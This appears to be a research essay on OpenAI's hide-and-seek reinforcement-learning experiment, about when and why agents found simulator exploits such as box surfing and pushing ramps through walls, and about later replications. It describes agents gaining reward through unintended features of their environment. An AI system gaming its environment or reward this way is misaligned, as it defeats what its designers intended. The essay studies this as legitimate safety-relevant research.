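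The anecdote in *AI Finds A Way* draws on OpenAI's post and on Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the collection. Clune did not co-write the hide-and-seek study, but OpenAI thanked him for feedback on it. Details missing from OpenAI's post, such as the infinite arena, therefore probably come from someone close to the project but not on the team.

### When the exploits appeared

Box surfing is the only exploit with a published date, about 380 million episodes into training. Baker and Wu's interview with Synced gives no dates for endless running or ramp removal, and Baker's interviews with Benson and Quanta Magazine don't date the other exploits either. The idea that agents find physics exploits only after long plateaus is therefore based on a single dated example.

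The way the games work gives some hints about when the other exploits emerged. Hiders gain little from removing ramps until seekers use them, which happened at about 100 million episodes in the main environment. Ramp removal could have spread soon after that, as ramp defence did. Launching could have helped seekers as soon as walls blocked their view, and the arena has walls from the start.

Endless running needed the fewest new skills. A hider had to grab one object and keep moving, without placing or locking it. Hiders could have learned this before they learned to build forts, within the first 25 million episodes. If they did, endless running would not have needed a long plateau. But the early builds differed from the published game, and OpenAI hasn't released training curves for them.

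### Bugs, design choices and missing rules

Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* traces it to the movement action that the designers gave the agents. Dharna and colleagues support their account by quoting OpenAI's explanation that surfing is possible because of the agents' "actuation mechanism", but they add "in MuJoCo" in square brackets, which makes the cause look like a fault in the simulator.

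OpenAI's original explanation is more accurate. MuJoCo applied the force it was given to the body it was given. Agents built in the same engine with legs that have to push against the ground could not surf in the same way. OpenAI was less careful in its launch announcement on Twitter, which described the agents as using tools "to break our simulated physics" (reproduced in The Sociable). A TechCrunch article republished by the World Economic Forum (2019) came closer to the truth when it called surfing "an unintended feature of the game world".

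Ramp removal is a bug in the strict sense. The walls should have stopped the ramps, and they failed to.

This difference matters when looking for exploits before training starts. A programmer can test for ramp removal without any agents by pressing a ramp hard against a corner and checking that it stays inside. Tests of individual components would not reveal surfing, because the moving force and the grab both work as specified. A tester would have to think of combining them on top of a box, and nobody at OpenAI did.

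Dharna and colleagues sort their anecdotes by whether the reward or the environment was flawed. They put hide-and-seek among the flawed environments, but concede that the endless running could have gone with the flawed rewards, because the researchers fixed it by changing both the reward and the environment.

Dharna and colleagues apply a similar test to an experiment with the video game StarCraft II. The agents learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them, so the game's competent built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary rules. Dharna and colleagues write that they would have counted the case as reward hacking if the researchers had used a penalty instead.

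Sorting exploits by their repair would put the same behaviour in different categories depending on which repair the programmers chose. It is more useful to ask whether the reward went to the outcome the designers wanted. In hide-and-seek it did, for all four exploits. Surfing and launching helped seekers see hiders, and removing ramps or running away kept hiders out of sight. Even the penalty for leaving the arena made up for a missing boundary rather than correcting a mistaken measure of hiding.

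### Walling in the seekers

Baker and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the game in which hiders had food to protect. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in. This behavior surprised the researchers and is harder to classify than the other results.

If a sample is one timestep and these games were also 240 timesteps long, 70 billion samples correspond to about 290 million episodes. The researchers report 35 billion and 140 billion samples for variants of the food game, or about 150 million and 580 million episodes on the same assumptions. Box surfing took a number of episodes of the same order of magnitude to appear.

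The hiders broke no physics by pushing the seekers into a corner and blocking their way out, since the same would work on a real object that offered no resistance. They could do it because the designers had frozen the seekers in a way that kept them from acting during preparation but still let them be pushed. The designers had not considered that hiders might use this time to move their opponents as well as rearrange the arena.

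Walling in the seekers is an exploit if the term covers any behaviour that earns reward through an unintended feature of the simulation. It isn't one if an exploit must violate real-world physics, but that definition also excludes endless running, which needs only open ground. The broader definition fits the cases better, though it depends on what the designers expected. For example, building a fort around the hiders and walling in the seekers both use a barrier put up during preparation to keep the seekers away, but OpenAI had predicted the first and was surprised by the second.

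A robotics example in *AI Finds A Way* raises the same problem. Researchers training a simulated humanoid to walk removed a rule that ended each attempt when the robot's torso dropped too low. The robot fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues later describe both this case and hide-and-seek as agents exploiting bugs in a physics engine's code. But nothing in the account suggests that the engine miscalculated the robot's movement. The researchers had been wrong to think such a gait impossible, much as OpenAI had been wrong about what frozen seekers could do.

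The food result is a second unexpected behaviour with a published figure for the training behind it, and it too came after a very large amount of play. It needed no fault in the physics, so physics exploits are evidently not the only behaviours that take a long time to emerge. The delay may depend more on how many unfamiliar steps a behaviour requires before it earns any reward.

### What case reports can establish

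A single clear observation proves that a simulator allows a behaviour and that training can find it. When the mechanism is known, as it is for box surfing, others can also test a prediction based on it. Surfing should disappear if the moving force stops working whenever an agent leaves the floor. The caption on ramp launching is too vague to support such a prediction.

Case reports can't establish how common an exploit is, because they leave out the runs in which nothing unusual happened. OpenAI has not stated how many training runs it did while developing the game, or in how many of them hiders ran away or pushed ramps through walls. If ramp removal occurred in three runs, for example, it would be very common out of four runs but rare out of four hundred.

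The way the team found exploits also affects which ones it could report. Wu's account to Synced suggests that researchers noticed them by watching games. If an exploit occurs in a share $f$ of games and someone watches $n$ games chosen at random, the chance of missing it is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

A researcher who watches 50 games has about a 60% chance of missing an exploit that occurs in 1% of games, but is almost certain to see one that occurs in half of them. Researchers are therefore much more likely to record exploits that have already spread than those that are still rare.

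Collections of anecdotes add a second selection effect. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, which excluded uneventful experiments. From 26 anecdotes covering the work of more than 100 researchers, they conclude that unexpected behaviour is common in modern AI. The range of examples suggests that such behaviour is not confined to one algorithm or kind of task. The anecdotes can't show how often it occurs, because nobody counted the experiments they came from.

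Even a rare exploit can matter for safety. Doyle reports that Baker told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that unexpected behaviours could become a safety problem in more complex environments. One documented case of an agent getting through a wall is reason enough to check the walls. But documented cases are poor evidence for whether rare discoveries usually take over an agent's behaviour, because the researchers would probably have missed an exploit that agents found a few times and then lost, which is the kind of case that would count against the claim.

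## Controlled experiments: what the later stages depended on

OpenAI also retrained the agents with parts of the setup changed to find out what the sequence of strategies depended on. Such a change can affect how agents discover a behaviour, how training amplifies it, or both.

Most of these tests, known as ablations, ran only as far as ramp defence, the fourth stage. The default setup reached that stage in 34 hours but took about four days to reach box surfing, so stopping early made comparing versions much faster.

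### Batch size

PPO averages over a batch of recorded play each time it adjusts the network's weights. The default batch in hide-and-seek was 64,000 chunks of 10 timesteps each, a fifth of what the buffer could hold. With this batch and a network of 1.6 million parameters, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion timesteps.

Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks barely changed the number of episodes the agents needed. Larger batches mainly saved time, because training took fewer adjustments. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents did not reach ramp defence. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* says these runs "never converged", while OpenAI's post more cautiously says they did not reach the stage in the allotted number of episodes. Neither gives that number, so the small batches may only have made learning much slower.

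The small-batch runs did not fail for lack of adjustments. If each chunk is reused equally often, a batch of 16,000 allows four times as many adjustments from the same amount of play as a batch of 64,000. But each adjustment rests on a poorer estimate of which actions were good. The random error in an average over $n$ independent chunks is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so cutting the batch from 64,000 to 16,000 doubles the error, and cutting it to 8,000 multiplies it by 2.8. Chunks from the same game are not fully independent, but the direction of the effect is the same.

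This most affects learning from rare successes. If seekers climb a ramp into a fort by chance in one game in 1,000, a batch of 64,000 chunks, which holds as many timesteps as 2,667 complete games, contains on average 2.7 games' worth of evidence that climbing earns reward. A batch of 16,000 contains 0.67. Over a whole run, both batch sizes produce the same number of climbs. But with the smaller batch, many adjustments are based on data without any climbs, and their random errors can undo what the agents learned from the last success.

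Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that noise of this kind can stall PPO completely. They treat each round of play and learning as one step of a noisy search. If the policy changes too much in each round for the amount of play collected, it jumps around a good solution without settling on it. In tests on simulated robots with 512 different bodies, stalled learning resumed immediately when they limited each change to the policy more strictly. In Kinetix, a large collection of physics tasks, training with the usual settings stalled within 10 billion timesteps, while collecting play from more than a million simulations in parallel kept performance rising up to a trillion timesteps.

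This is a plausible explanation for the failed hide-and-seek runs, but the two experiments varied slightly different things. Beukman and colleagues changed how much play the algorithm collects before it updates the policy that plays the games, while OpenAI changed how much play goes into a single adjustment. Beukman and colleagues also studied only tasks in which small improvements in behaviour bring small improvements in reward. Box surfing isn't such a task, because a seeker that has dragged a box halfway to a locked ramp receives the same −1 per timestep as one that stands still. A larger batch can make better use of successful surfing, but only after a seeker has succeeded at it.

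*SRL* (2023), another group's paper on a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, reproduced the first four stages and reports that this required an extremely large batch, for example 320,000 timesteps of play. That equals the smallest batch that worked for OpenAI, which was 32,000 chunks of 10 timesteps.

### Randomised arenas

In the default game, almost everything about the arena changes from one episode to the next. Baker and colleagues removed this variety step by step while keeping the batch size constant, and recorded how many stages the agents reached:

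| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

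All six stages emerged with just one hider and one seeker, as long as the arena had walls. Neither box surfing nor the defence against it therefore requires teamwork.

Walls made the largest difference. Three pairs of rows differ only in whether the arena has walls, and in each pair the version without walls reached fewer stages. Fixing the number and shape of the boxes made no difference, with or without walls. Team size mattered only in the open arena, where teams of one to three reached four stages and single agents reached two.

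Walls probably help because they leave hiders with less to build. A hider in a room can close the doorway with a box or two, but in an open arena it has to surround itself with boxes within 96 timesteps. Several hiders can share that job, which would explain why only the larger teams got beyond the second stage without walls. Seekers also have little reason to climb ramps until hiders are inside closed forts. Hiders in the less varied arenas sometimes just ran away, using a box as a movable shield, much as they did in the endless-running exploit.

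The table doesn't separate the effect of having walls from the effect of varying them, because none of its rows has walls in fixed places. The simpler quadrant environment is close to that missing case. It has a single room in one corner, with fixed walls and one or two doors whose positions change. Agents there still went through the first four stages, so ramp defence doesn't require random walls, although this environment also made fort building easier by placing two boxes inside the room at the start. Surfing was very unlikely to emerge there, because the hiders defended themselves by pulling the only ramp into the room, which left the seekers nothing to climb.

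Baker and colleagues observe that only a very specific set of actions with tools increases the reward, and that random arenas help agents find it even though they have to cope with more situations. One likely reason is that some random layouts are much easier than others. If layouts of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all games, and a behaviour succeeds by accident with probability $p_k$ in each, its overall chance per game is

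$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

A few easy layouts can dominate this sum. Suppose the chance of an accidental ramp climb is one in 10 million in most games, but one in 1,000 when the ramp starts against the wall of a shelter. If 1% of games start that way, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, a hundred times higher than in a typical layout. Because the same network plays every layout, what it learns in the easy games can carry over to harder ones. A single fixed layout might happen to be easy, but if it is hard, the agents have no easier games to learn from. Later researchers tested this idea more directly by choosing the layouts.

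### What the critic could see

OpenAI also trained agents with a critic that received only what the agent could observe, instead of the full state of the arena. With the same computing budget, these agents never got past ramp use.

The limited critic slowed agents only moderately until the hiders had to learn ramp defence, when it became a serious obstacle. Agents with the full critic reached ramp use after 76.6 million episodes and 19.7 hours. Those with the limited critic took 89.2 million episodes, 16% more, and 22.1 hours.

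The timing of rewards suggests why. Suppose a hider drags a ramp away at timestep 60, which stops a seeker from using it to break into the fort at timestep 120. With OpenAI's settings, a prediction error 60 timesteps after an action directly adds only about 4% of its size to the credit for that action, so most of the credit has to come from the critic's earlier predictions. A critic with the full state can learn to predict more reward for the hiders as soon as the ramp is out of reach. A critic that shares the hider's view loses sight of the ramp when the hider turns away. It also can't see a seeker pushing a ramp up to the outside of the fort, so it may not lower its prediction until the seeker comes over the wall.

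*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses this advantage mathematically. An agent's memory summarises its past observations incompletely, so histories that call for different beliefs about the world can leave the agent in the same internal state, which is called aliasing. A critic that has only the internal state must assign the same value to all of those histories. Lambrechts and colleagues derived upper limits on the learning error after a given amount of training. The limit for a critic without the true state includes extra terms due to aliasing, which disappear when the critic receives the true state.

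Their proof covers much simpler networks than OpenAI's and a different policy-gradient method, and a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The theory does fit the hide-and-seek result, since a hider inside a fort often can't tell where the ramps are. In this theory, the extra information speeds up learning but doesn't change which policy is best, so agents with the limited critic might have learned ramp defence eventually.

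Giving the critic more information does not always help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a critic given only the state, without the agent's history, can push the policy in a systematically wrong direction. Critics given both avoid this bias, but in theory their gradients are noisier than those of any other type compared. They often perform well anyway, because values are easier to learn from the state and history together. In hide-and-seek, that benefit evidently outweighed any extra noise.

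The design of the policy network mattered much less than the critic's view. OpenAI replaced the attention mechanism with simple pooling, which combines the information about all objects without first weighing them against one another. Agents with the simpler network still reached ramp defence. They needed more episodes (145.4 million instead of 132.3 million) but less time (30.8 hours instead of 34), because the network required less computation.

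These timings also raise doubts about how quickly the hiders responded to ramps. With the default setup, the seekers began using ramps after 76.6 million episodes in one comparison, and the hiders began defending against them after 132.3 million in another. If both figures come from the same runs, the hiders took about 56 million episodes to respond, not the 10 million given in the paper's description of the stages. Ramp use could then have spread among the seekers much more slowly than the 10 million figure suggests.

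### Shared policies, locks and long boxes

Agents with separate policies also went through all six stages, but they needed more games than agents that shared network weights. OpenAI did not publish how many more.

Sharing helps because every agent's experience trains the same network. When one seeker climbs a ramp, the resulting update to the network makes climbing more likely for all of them. With separate networks, each seeker has to learn from its own successes. Hiders and seekers also shared weights with each other, so the seekers may have benefited from the hiders' practice at dragging boxes. In the runs with separate policies, the seekers learned to surf without this help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) also reports more efficient learning when agents with the same observations and actions share their networks.

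The rule for locks had a larger effect. Baker and colleagues write that giving each agent its own lock, instead of one that its whole team can open, could "drastically increase" the amount of training needed. They give no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that agents use the lock at random early in training. If only the agent that locked a box can unlock it, a hider can easily block its teammates by locking a box in a useless place, whereas with team locks any teammate can unlock it. The two rules should be equivalent in one-against-one games, so team locks can't be a requirement for box surfing.

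Changing the minimum number of long boxes, which is three in the default game, could also drastically increase the training needed. A long box closes a wider gap, so hiders need fewer boxes for a fort and are much more likely to build one by accident. If a hider places each box usefully one time in ten, it closes a gap that needs two boxes once in 100 attempts, but a gap that needs four only once in 10,000. Long boxes probably matter less for surfing itself, since the seeker in the paper's illustration of surfing rides a square box.

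OpenAI measured the effect of a harder building task in a variant of the game that included food. Three hiders, two seekers and eight long boxes were placed in an otherwise empty area without outer walls. A piece of food appeared in a central square, and each time a hider ate it, a new piece appeared elsewhere in the square. To eat safely wherever the food appeared, the hiders had to build a fort around the whole square.

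When the side of the square was a sixth of the side of the room, the hiders learned this after about 15 billion samples of play. When it was a fifth, they needed about 45 billion. When it was a quarter, they built only a small fort and ignored the food. The small fort already kept them from being seen, so they had little to gain from extending it until the extension was almost complete.

### From ramp defence to box surfing

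The experiments with batch size and the critic show little about what box surfing needed, because they ended before the long plateau began. Surfing relied far more on unfamiliar actions than ramp defence did, so a setting that hardly affects ramp defence could have a large effect on surfing. For example, halving the batch to 32,000 chunks did little harm before ramp defence, but it might still have changed the 270-million-episode wait for surfing.

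Only the randomisation table and the runs with separate policies include results for the sixth stage. The table doesn't give the number of episodes or seeds behind each result. The missing episode counts matter most for the open arena, where teams reached four stages. A run of the default game would also have reached only four if it had stopped at 300 million episodes. The open-arena agents may have trained too briefly to learn surfing, so their result doesn't show that surfing needs walls.

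The broader pattern is less likely to be an accident. If walls had no effect and the three six-stage results were spread at random over the seven rows, they would all fall on the three rows with walls one time in 35. The result for teams in the open arena could still have changed with longer training. Short training is a less likely explanation for the three rows with two stages, because those agents had not learned to use ramps, which took about 100 million episodes in the default game.

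A more direct test would start from a policy saved just after ramp defence, change one factor, and count the episodes until seekers surf regularly. Beukman and colleagues did this when they restarted their stalled robots with different settings. In hide-and-seek, each run could take almost three days, and each condition would need several seeds. OpenAI did not report such an experiment.

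## Repeat runs and new versions of the game, 2022 to 2026

Since 2019, several groups have repeated the hide-and-seek training, some with OpenAI's settings and others with a smaller arena or different rules. Their studies are a better guide than OpenAI's three published runs to how often training reaches a given stage, but they contain much less about box surfing.

### How often runs reach ramp use and ramp defence

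The best figures come from OpenAI's *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), which trained at least eight seeds under each of several conditions. It used the simpler quadrant environment, which has a single corner room, and each game had two hiders, two seekers, two boxes and one ramp. Ingmar Kanitscheider had also co-written the original study.

Kanitscheider and Edwards enlarged this arena from 6 to 9 metres and doubled the episode length to 160 timesteps so that agents had time to cross it. They expected the larger space to slow learning. Agents find a new skill only when they move an object in a helpful way by chance, which happens less often when everything is further apart.

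Agents soon learned to chase and to barricade themselves in every condition, but they reached the next two stages much less often. When the program placed the ramp and boxes at random, 60% of seeds reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence. A researcher who trained only one seed would most likely have concluded that hiders in this arena don't learn to defend against ramps.

These rates don't apply to the main environment, which has more objects and longer games, but they show how little three runs can establish. If each run had only a 50% chance of reaching box surfing, all three would still reach it one time in eight.

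The purpose of the study was to improve on random layouts. Kanitscheider and Edwards trained a second program, the teacher, to choose where the ramp and boxes start. The teacher earned reward for layouts that seemed likely to teach the agents something, and the study compared three ways of measuring this:

- **Value prediction error** is the gap between the critic's prediction and the return estimated from play.
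- **Value disagreement** is the gap between two critics that start from different random weights and learn from the same games. Once the agents have nothing more to learn from a layout, the two predictions should converge.
- **Policy disagreement** is the gap between the agents' policy and a second network trained to imitate it.

Kanitscheider and Edwards tested all the agents on random layouts, since a teacher could otherwise make its agents look good by choosing easy layouts.

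| How the layouts were chosen | Seeds reaching ramp use | Seeds reaching ramp defence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Value prediction error | 100% | 100% |

The difference between random layouts and value disagreement is unlikely to be luck, even with so few seeds. If the percentages for ramp defence represent two runs out of eight and eight out of nine, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 2% of the time.

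Prediction error did slightly better than value disagreement in hide-and-seek. But some layouts have unpredictable outcomes no matter how much the agents practise, and a teacher using prediction error keeps choosing them because the error stays high. Kanitscheider and Edwards saw this happen in a separate maze task, where value disagreement was much more robust.

The teacher performed much worse when it also chose where the agents started than when it placed only the ramp and boxes. Kanitscheider and Edwards suspect that random starting positions stop the teacher from settling on too narrow a set of layouts.

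The percentages don't show how much the teacher helps agents discover ramp use and how much it helps them repeat it. A teacher that puts the ramp next to a barricade makes an accidental climb more likely. If it keeps offering similar layouts after the first climb, it also gives the agents more chances to climb again. Either effect would raise the share of seeds that reach ramp use.

Kanitscheider and Edwards also observed that when a new skill emerged, the critic's predictions shifted rapidly in most situations, while action probabilities often changed substantially only at key moments, such as when an agent picked up a ramp. This may be why value disagreement was a better guide for the teacher than policy disagreement.

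The pattern makes sense because a critic predicts the average result of the games it learns from. If seekers break into forts in a share $f$ of games and each break-in lowers the hiders' score by $L$ points, the hiders' predicted score falls by about $fL$ from the first timestep, long before anyone touches the ramp. A rapid fall in the predictions therefore suggests that $f$ rose rapidly. This gives some support to the idea that a skill spreads quickly once agents start to learn it. But Kanitscheider and Edwards call the observation anecdotal, and it concerns intended uses of a ramp, since agents in this version of the game did not reach the surfing stage.

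### Starting games in the middle

In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) saved situations from earlier games and started new games from them. With a teacher that arranges the objects, the agents still play each game from the beginning.

They explain the advantage with a version of rock-paper-scissors. Player one earns a point only by winning $n$ rounds in a row, and any loss or draw ends the game with no points for anyone. If both sides play at random, player one succeeds with probability

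$$\frac{1}{3^n},$$

which for ten rounds is one game in 59,049. If training starts at the last round, player one wins a third of the time and quickly learns what reaching that round is worth. Training can then move back to the round before, where a win now leads to a situation of known value, and so on to the start. The amount of play needed grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $3^n$. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with up to ten rounds.

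Hide-and-seek has no numbered rounds to work back through, so their algorithm needs another way to choose its starting points. It gives each saved situation $s$ a weight

$$w(s) = \alpha\left(\overline{\Delta V}(s)\right)^2 + \text{Var}\left[V(s)\right].$$

$\overline{\Delta V}(s)$ is the average change in the two sides' value estimates since the previous checkpoint. $\text{Var}[V(s)]$ measures how much the two estimates disagree, after reversing the sign of one because one side's gain is the other's loss. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm starts more games from situations with a high weight, where the agents are still learning or uncertain. It starts 30% of games in the ordinary way.

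Chen and colleagues tested the method in a quadrant environment with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The agents went through all four stages, up to ramp defence, with half as much play as ordinary self-play needed. While the hiders were learning to build forts, the algorithm tended to start games with them already inside the room. Later it tended to start games with the seeker close to a wall, where the seeker was likely to use the ramp.

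Box surfing resembles the rock-paper-scissors example because a seeker has to complete several steps before any of them earns a reward. Ordinary PPO soon discards each piece of play, so a seeker that gets on top of a box by chance may not return there for a very long time. An algorithm that saved the situation could put the seeker back on the box thousands of times. The first visit would still depend on chance, since the algorithm can only save situations that some agent has already reached.

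Chen and colleagues could hardly have seen surfing in their own experiment, because it had only one ramp and one box, and hiders who secured both left the seeker nothing to climb or ride. They treat ramp defence as the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. That claim assumes that the physics works as intended. A similar assumption had already proved wrong in the main environment, where seekers learned to surf on boxes.

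### Faster training and a small replication

*SRL* is the closest repeat of the original experiment. It used the same environment settings, policy network and PPO settings as OpenAI, but a newly written training system. OpenAI had never released its own system, Rapid, and the publicly available systems that the SRL team tried could not handle training on this scale.

The new system reached ramp defence up to three times faster than Rapid when it used the same computing architecture. It was up to five times faster when graphics processors also chose the agents' actions, and the agents needed less play in that setup. The SRL team attributes part of the gain to fresher data. In a large cluster, games can reach the learning program after the policy has changed, and PPO learns less from games played by an outdated policy.

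The team then doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the games. Hiders had to search more ground for boxes and ramps in the same short preparation phase, and training took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence with the same computing resources. Doubling those resources, to more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 graphics processors, halved the training time again in one of the two setups but brought little improvement in the other.

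These runs show that the first four stages don't depend on anything peculiar to OpenAI's private software, but they don't go beyond the fourth stage. *SRL* describes the original study as having found four stages. OpenAI's runs needed about 97 hours to reach box surfing, so a system five times faster might have reached it in roughly 20 hours if the speed-up had lasted. The *SRL* team apparently had the means to look for surfing but measured progress by the number of ramps locked during preparation.

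Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, made a much looser copy with far less computing power. The agents could fly, so the researchers left out the ramps and gave the rooms windows as well as doors. Hiders learned with PPO and seekers with a different algorithm. The hiders trained through four levels of increasing difficulty and received extra reward for closing a door or window.

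The agents reached two stages, chasing and fort building. Kamal and colleagues also count seekers flying up through a window as ramp use, but this involves no tool. The extra reward makes fort building weaker evidence here than in OpenAI's game, where hiders had to discover for themselves that blocking a doorway was useful. When trained without the four levels for comparison, hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps.

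Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure, however, counts episodes of 240 timesteps each, so it amounts to 6 billion timesteps. The smaller experiment still needed far fewer timesteps, but it also had an easier task and a more helpful reward, so the comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better.

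In the paper's conclusion, Kamal and colleagues describe two kinds of cheating that exploited the physics. Seekers sometimes passed through walls in high-speed collisions, and hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid the penalty for being hit. They don't say when in training either behaviour appeared or how often, but the latest point in training they discuss is about 18 million steps, as much play as 75,000 of OpenAI's episodes. Some simulator flaws evidently appear without anything like the long plateau before box surfing. An agent can hit a wall too fast in a single movement, whereas surfing takes several steps in the right order.

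It is less clear that the seekers learned to go through walls on purpose. If they only did it by accident now and then, they had at most discovered the exploit. Kamal and colleagues did not report that it became more frequent, so they did not show that training had amplified it.

### Box surfing outside OpenAI

As of December 2026, no group outside OpenAI appears to have published a run in which seekers learned to surf on boxes. The four later training studies report at most four stages, and three of them are not fully independent because they share an author with the 2019 paper. Kanitscheider worked on *AutoDIME*, and Yi Wu co-wrote both *SRL* and the study by Chen and colleagues. The study by Kamal and colleagues has no author in common with the 2019 paper, but its seekers could fly and so didn't need to surf.

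The later studies mostly set out to make training faster, so the lack of a replication doesn't mean that anyone tried and failed. Ramp defence is a convenient stopping point for these studies because it arrives relatively early and is easy to measure. Smaller arenas also leave little opportunity for surfing. Anyone repeating the full experiment would have to supply their own large-scale training system. In May 2024 a user of the released code asked on OpenAI's Issues page whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training.

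Box surfing very likely happened. OpenAI explained how it works, and anyone can check the explanation in the released environment without training an agent, by placing a seeker on a box and making it grab the box and move. OpenAI also saw the behaviour under several conditions.

The timing is much less certain. The 380 million episodes figure comes from one team's runs, and *AutoDIME* found that even the arrival of ramp use can vary greatly from seed to seed. Another group might find that surfing usually appears after 200 million episodes, or that half of all runs never reach it within 500 million. Either result would change what can be concluded about long plateaus, though not whether the exploit exists. For now, the 270-million-episode wait is better treated as one observation of how long such a discovery can take than as a typical value.

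### The cost of a full run

Computing cost used to be a good reason not to attempt such a test. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, measured how fast OpenAI's released simulator ran on a desktop computer with a 32-thread processor. It managed about 6,900 timesteps per second. The 380 million episodes before box surfing contain

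$$380{,}000{,}000 \times 240 = 91.2 \text{ billion timesteps},$$

so at that speed the simulation alone would take about 153 days.

Their own simulator, Madrona, runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor. It keeps the data for all the games together, so that the processor can carry out the same operation on many of them at the same time. A version of hide-and-seek with three hiders and two seekers reached 1.9 million timesteps per second on a single RTX 4090, a card sold for gaming computers. At this speed,

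$$\frac{91.2 \text{ billion}}{1.9 \text{ million per second}} \approx 48{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over 13 hours.

This leaves out the time needed to choose actions and update the networks. In preliminary training tests, simulation took up 54% of the total time, so a run that reaches box surfing would take about 25 hours. Shacklett and colleagues estimate that the complete sequence of strategies would take 115 billion timesteps, or about a day and a half. They projected that time from the simulator's speed and do not report training agents that far.

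If the projection is right, one graphics card could train ten seeds to 380 million episodes each in less than two weeks. Ten runs would give a first idea of how much the start of surfing varies between seeds. Researchers could also record how often seekers surf throughout training, which OpenAI did not report.

A run in Madrona would not be an exact repeat, because Madrona uses its own physics code instead of MuJoCo. Surfing should still be possible if the new version copies OpenAI's rules for moving and grabbing. Pushing ramps through walls is less likely to work, since it depends on the contact physics. Comparing the two simulators could therefore help show which exploits come from the game's rules and which come from errors in the physics.

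### Pretrained agents that keep notes

All the agents described so far began with random behaviour and learned only through changes to their network weights. In *AgentGarten* (October 2026), Chi, Miao and colleagues instead gave the game to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already learned about objects and tools from its training data.

One hider and one seeker take turns. The hider prepares the arena first, then hands over control. Each agent acts by writing short Python programs and sees the arena only through first-person images, which a video model generates from the simulator's geometry. Unlike OpenAI's original agents, which received the positions of objects in view, these agents receive no object positions.

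The agents learn by keeping notes. Each role starts with an empty playbook, to which it adds short files containing one lesson each. After a round of five games, each role reviews its own programs and the images it saw, works out what went wrong and adds new files. The agents in the next round receive these notes and decide which apply.

Hiders built shelters with movable panels by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10. Each round had five games, so these stages took at most 20 and 50 games. OpenAI's agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes to reach the corresponding stages.

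Chi and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a direct ratio of sample efficiency. OpenAI's agents had to learn from scratch how objects move and what a ramp can do, whereas GPT-6 Astra already had a general idea of ramps and shelters and mainly struggled to carry out a plan correctly from what it could see. The paper's abstract is less careful, and describes the difference between four rounds and millions as a substantial gain in learning efficiency. GPT-6 Astra had probably also read about the 2019 experiment, which received wide press coverage, so even the idea of using a ramp this way may not have been new to it.

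*AgentGarten* reports no exploit in hide-and-seek. It describes only intended uses of the objects: blocking an entrance with a panel, climbing a ramp over a wall, and moving the ramp closer after a jump fell short. It doesn't report ramp defence either, so the agents had not reached the stage that gave OpenAI's seekers a reason to surf. A few dozen games are not enough to conclude that pretrained agents avoid exploits, particularly as the study was not designed to find them.

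The retry with the ramp shows a different way for a discovery to come into regular use. A PPO agent that falls short needs many small changes to its policy before it places the ramp better. The seeker in *AgentGarten* saw what had gone wrong and corrected it on the next attempt. If it then writes the lesson down, every later seeker can read it, so a single success could in principle spread to the whole next round. An exploit could spread in the same way if an agent recognised it and thought it worth recording.

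## Why a rare success stays rare and then spreads: the theory

The published record doesn't show whether the long plateau before box surfing was mostly time before agents discovered the exploit or mostly time in which a rare success slowly became common. Theory can't settle this either, but it suggests how long each process can take and what each would look like in a training log.

*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) models discovery and amplification on separate time scales in a population of agents that learn from one another. Once some agents have the best policy, the others can learn it from them, but if none has it, random mutation must first produce it, which takes longer. In hide-and-seek, the random sampling of actions corresponds to mutation, and updates to the shared network weights correspond to passing a policy on.

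### Discovery: small chances multiply

Box surfing takes about five steps, which all have to succeed in the right order. If $q_i$ is the probability of step $i$ once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of completing a chain of $k$ steps is

$$P = q_1\, q_2 \cdots q_k.$$

If a success requires five steps, each with a one in 10 chance, it happens once in 100,000 games on average. Halving each step's chance to one in 20 makes success 32 times rarer, or one in 3.2 million games.

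The same multiplication also means that seekers that practise dragging boxes or climbing ramps for other reasons become more likely to surf by accident, even if none has done it before. Seekers may therefore be learning useful skills during part of a plateau, even though a count of surfing wouldn't show it.

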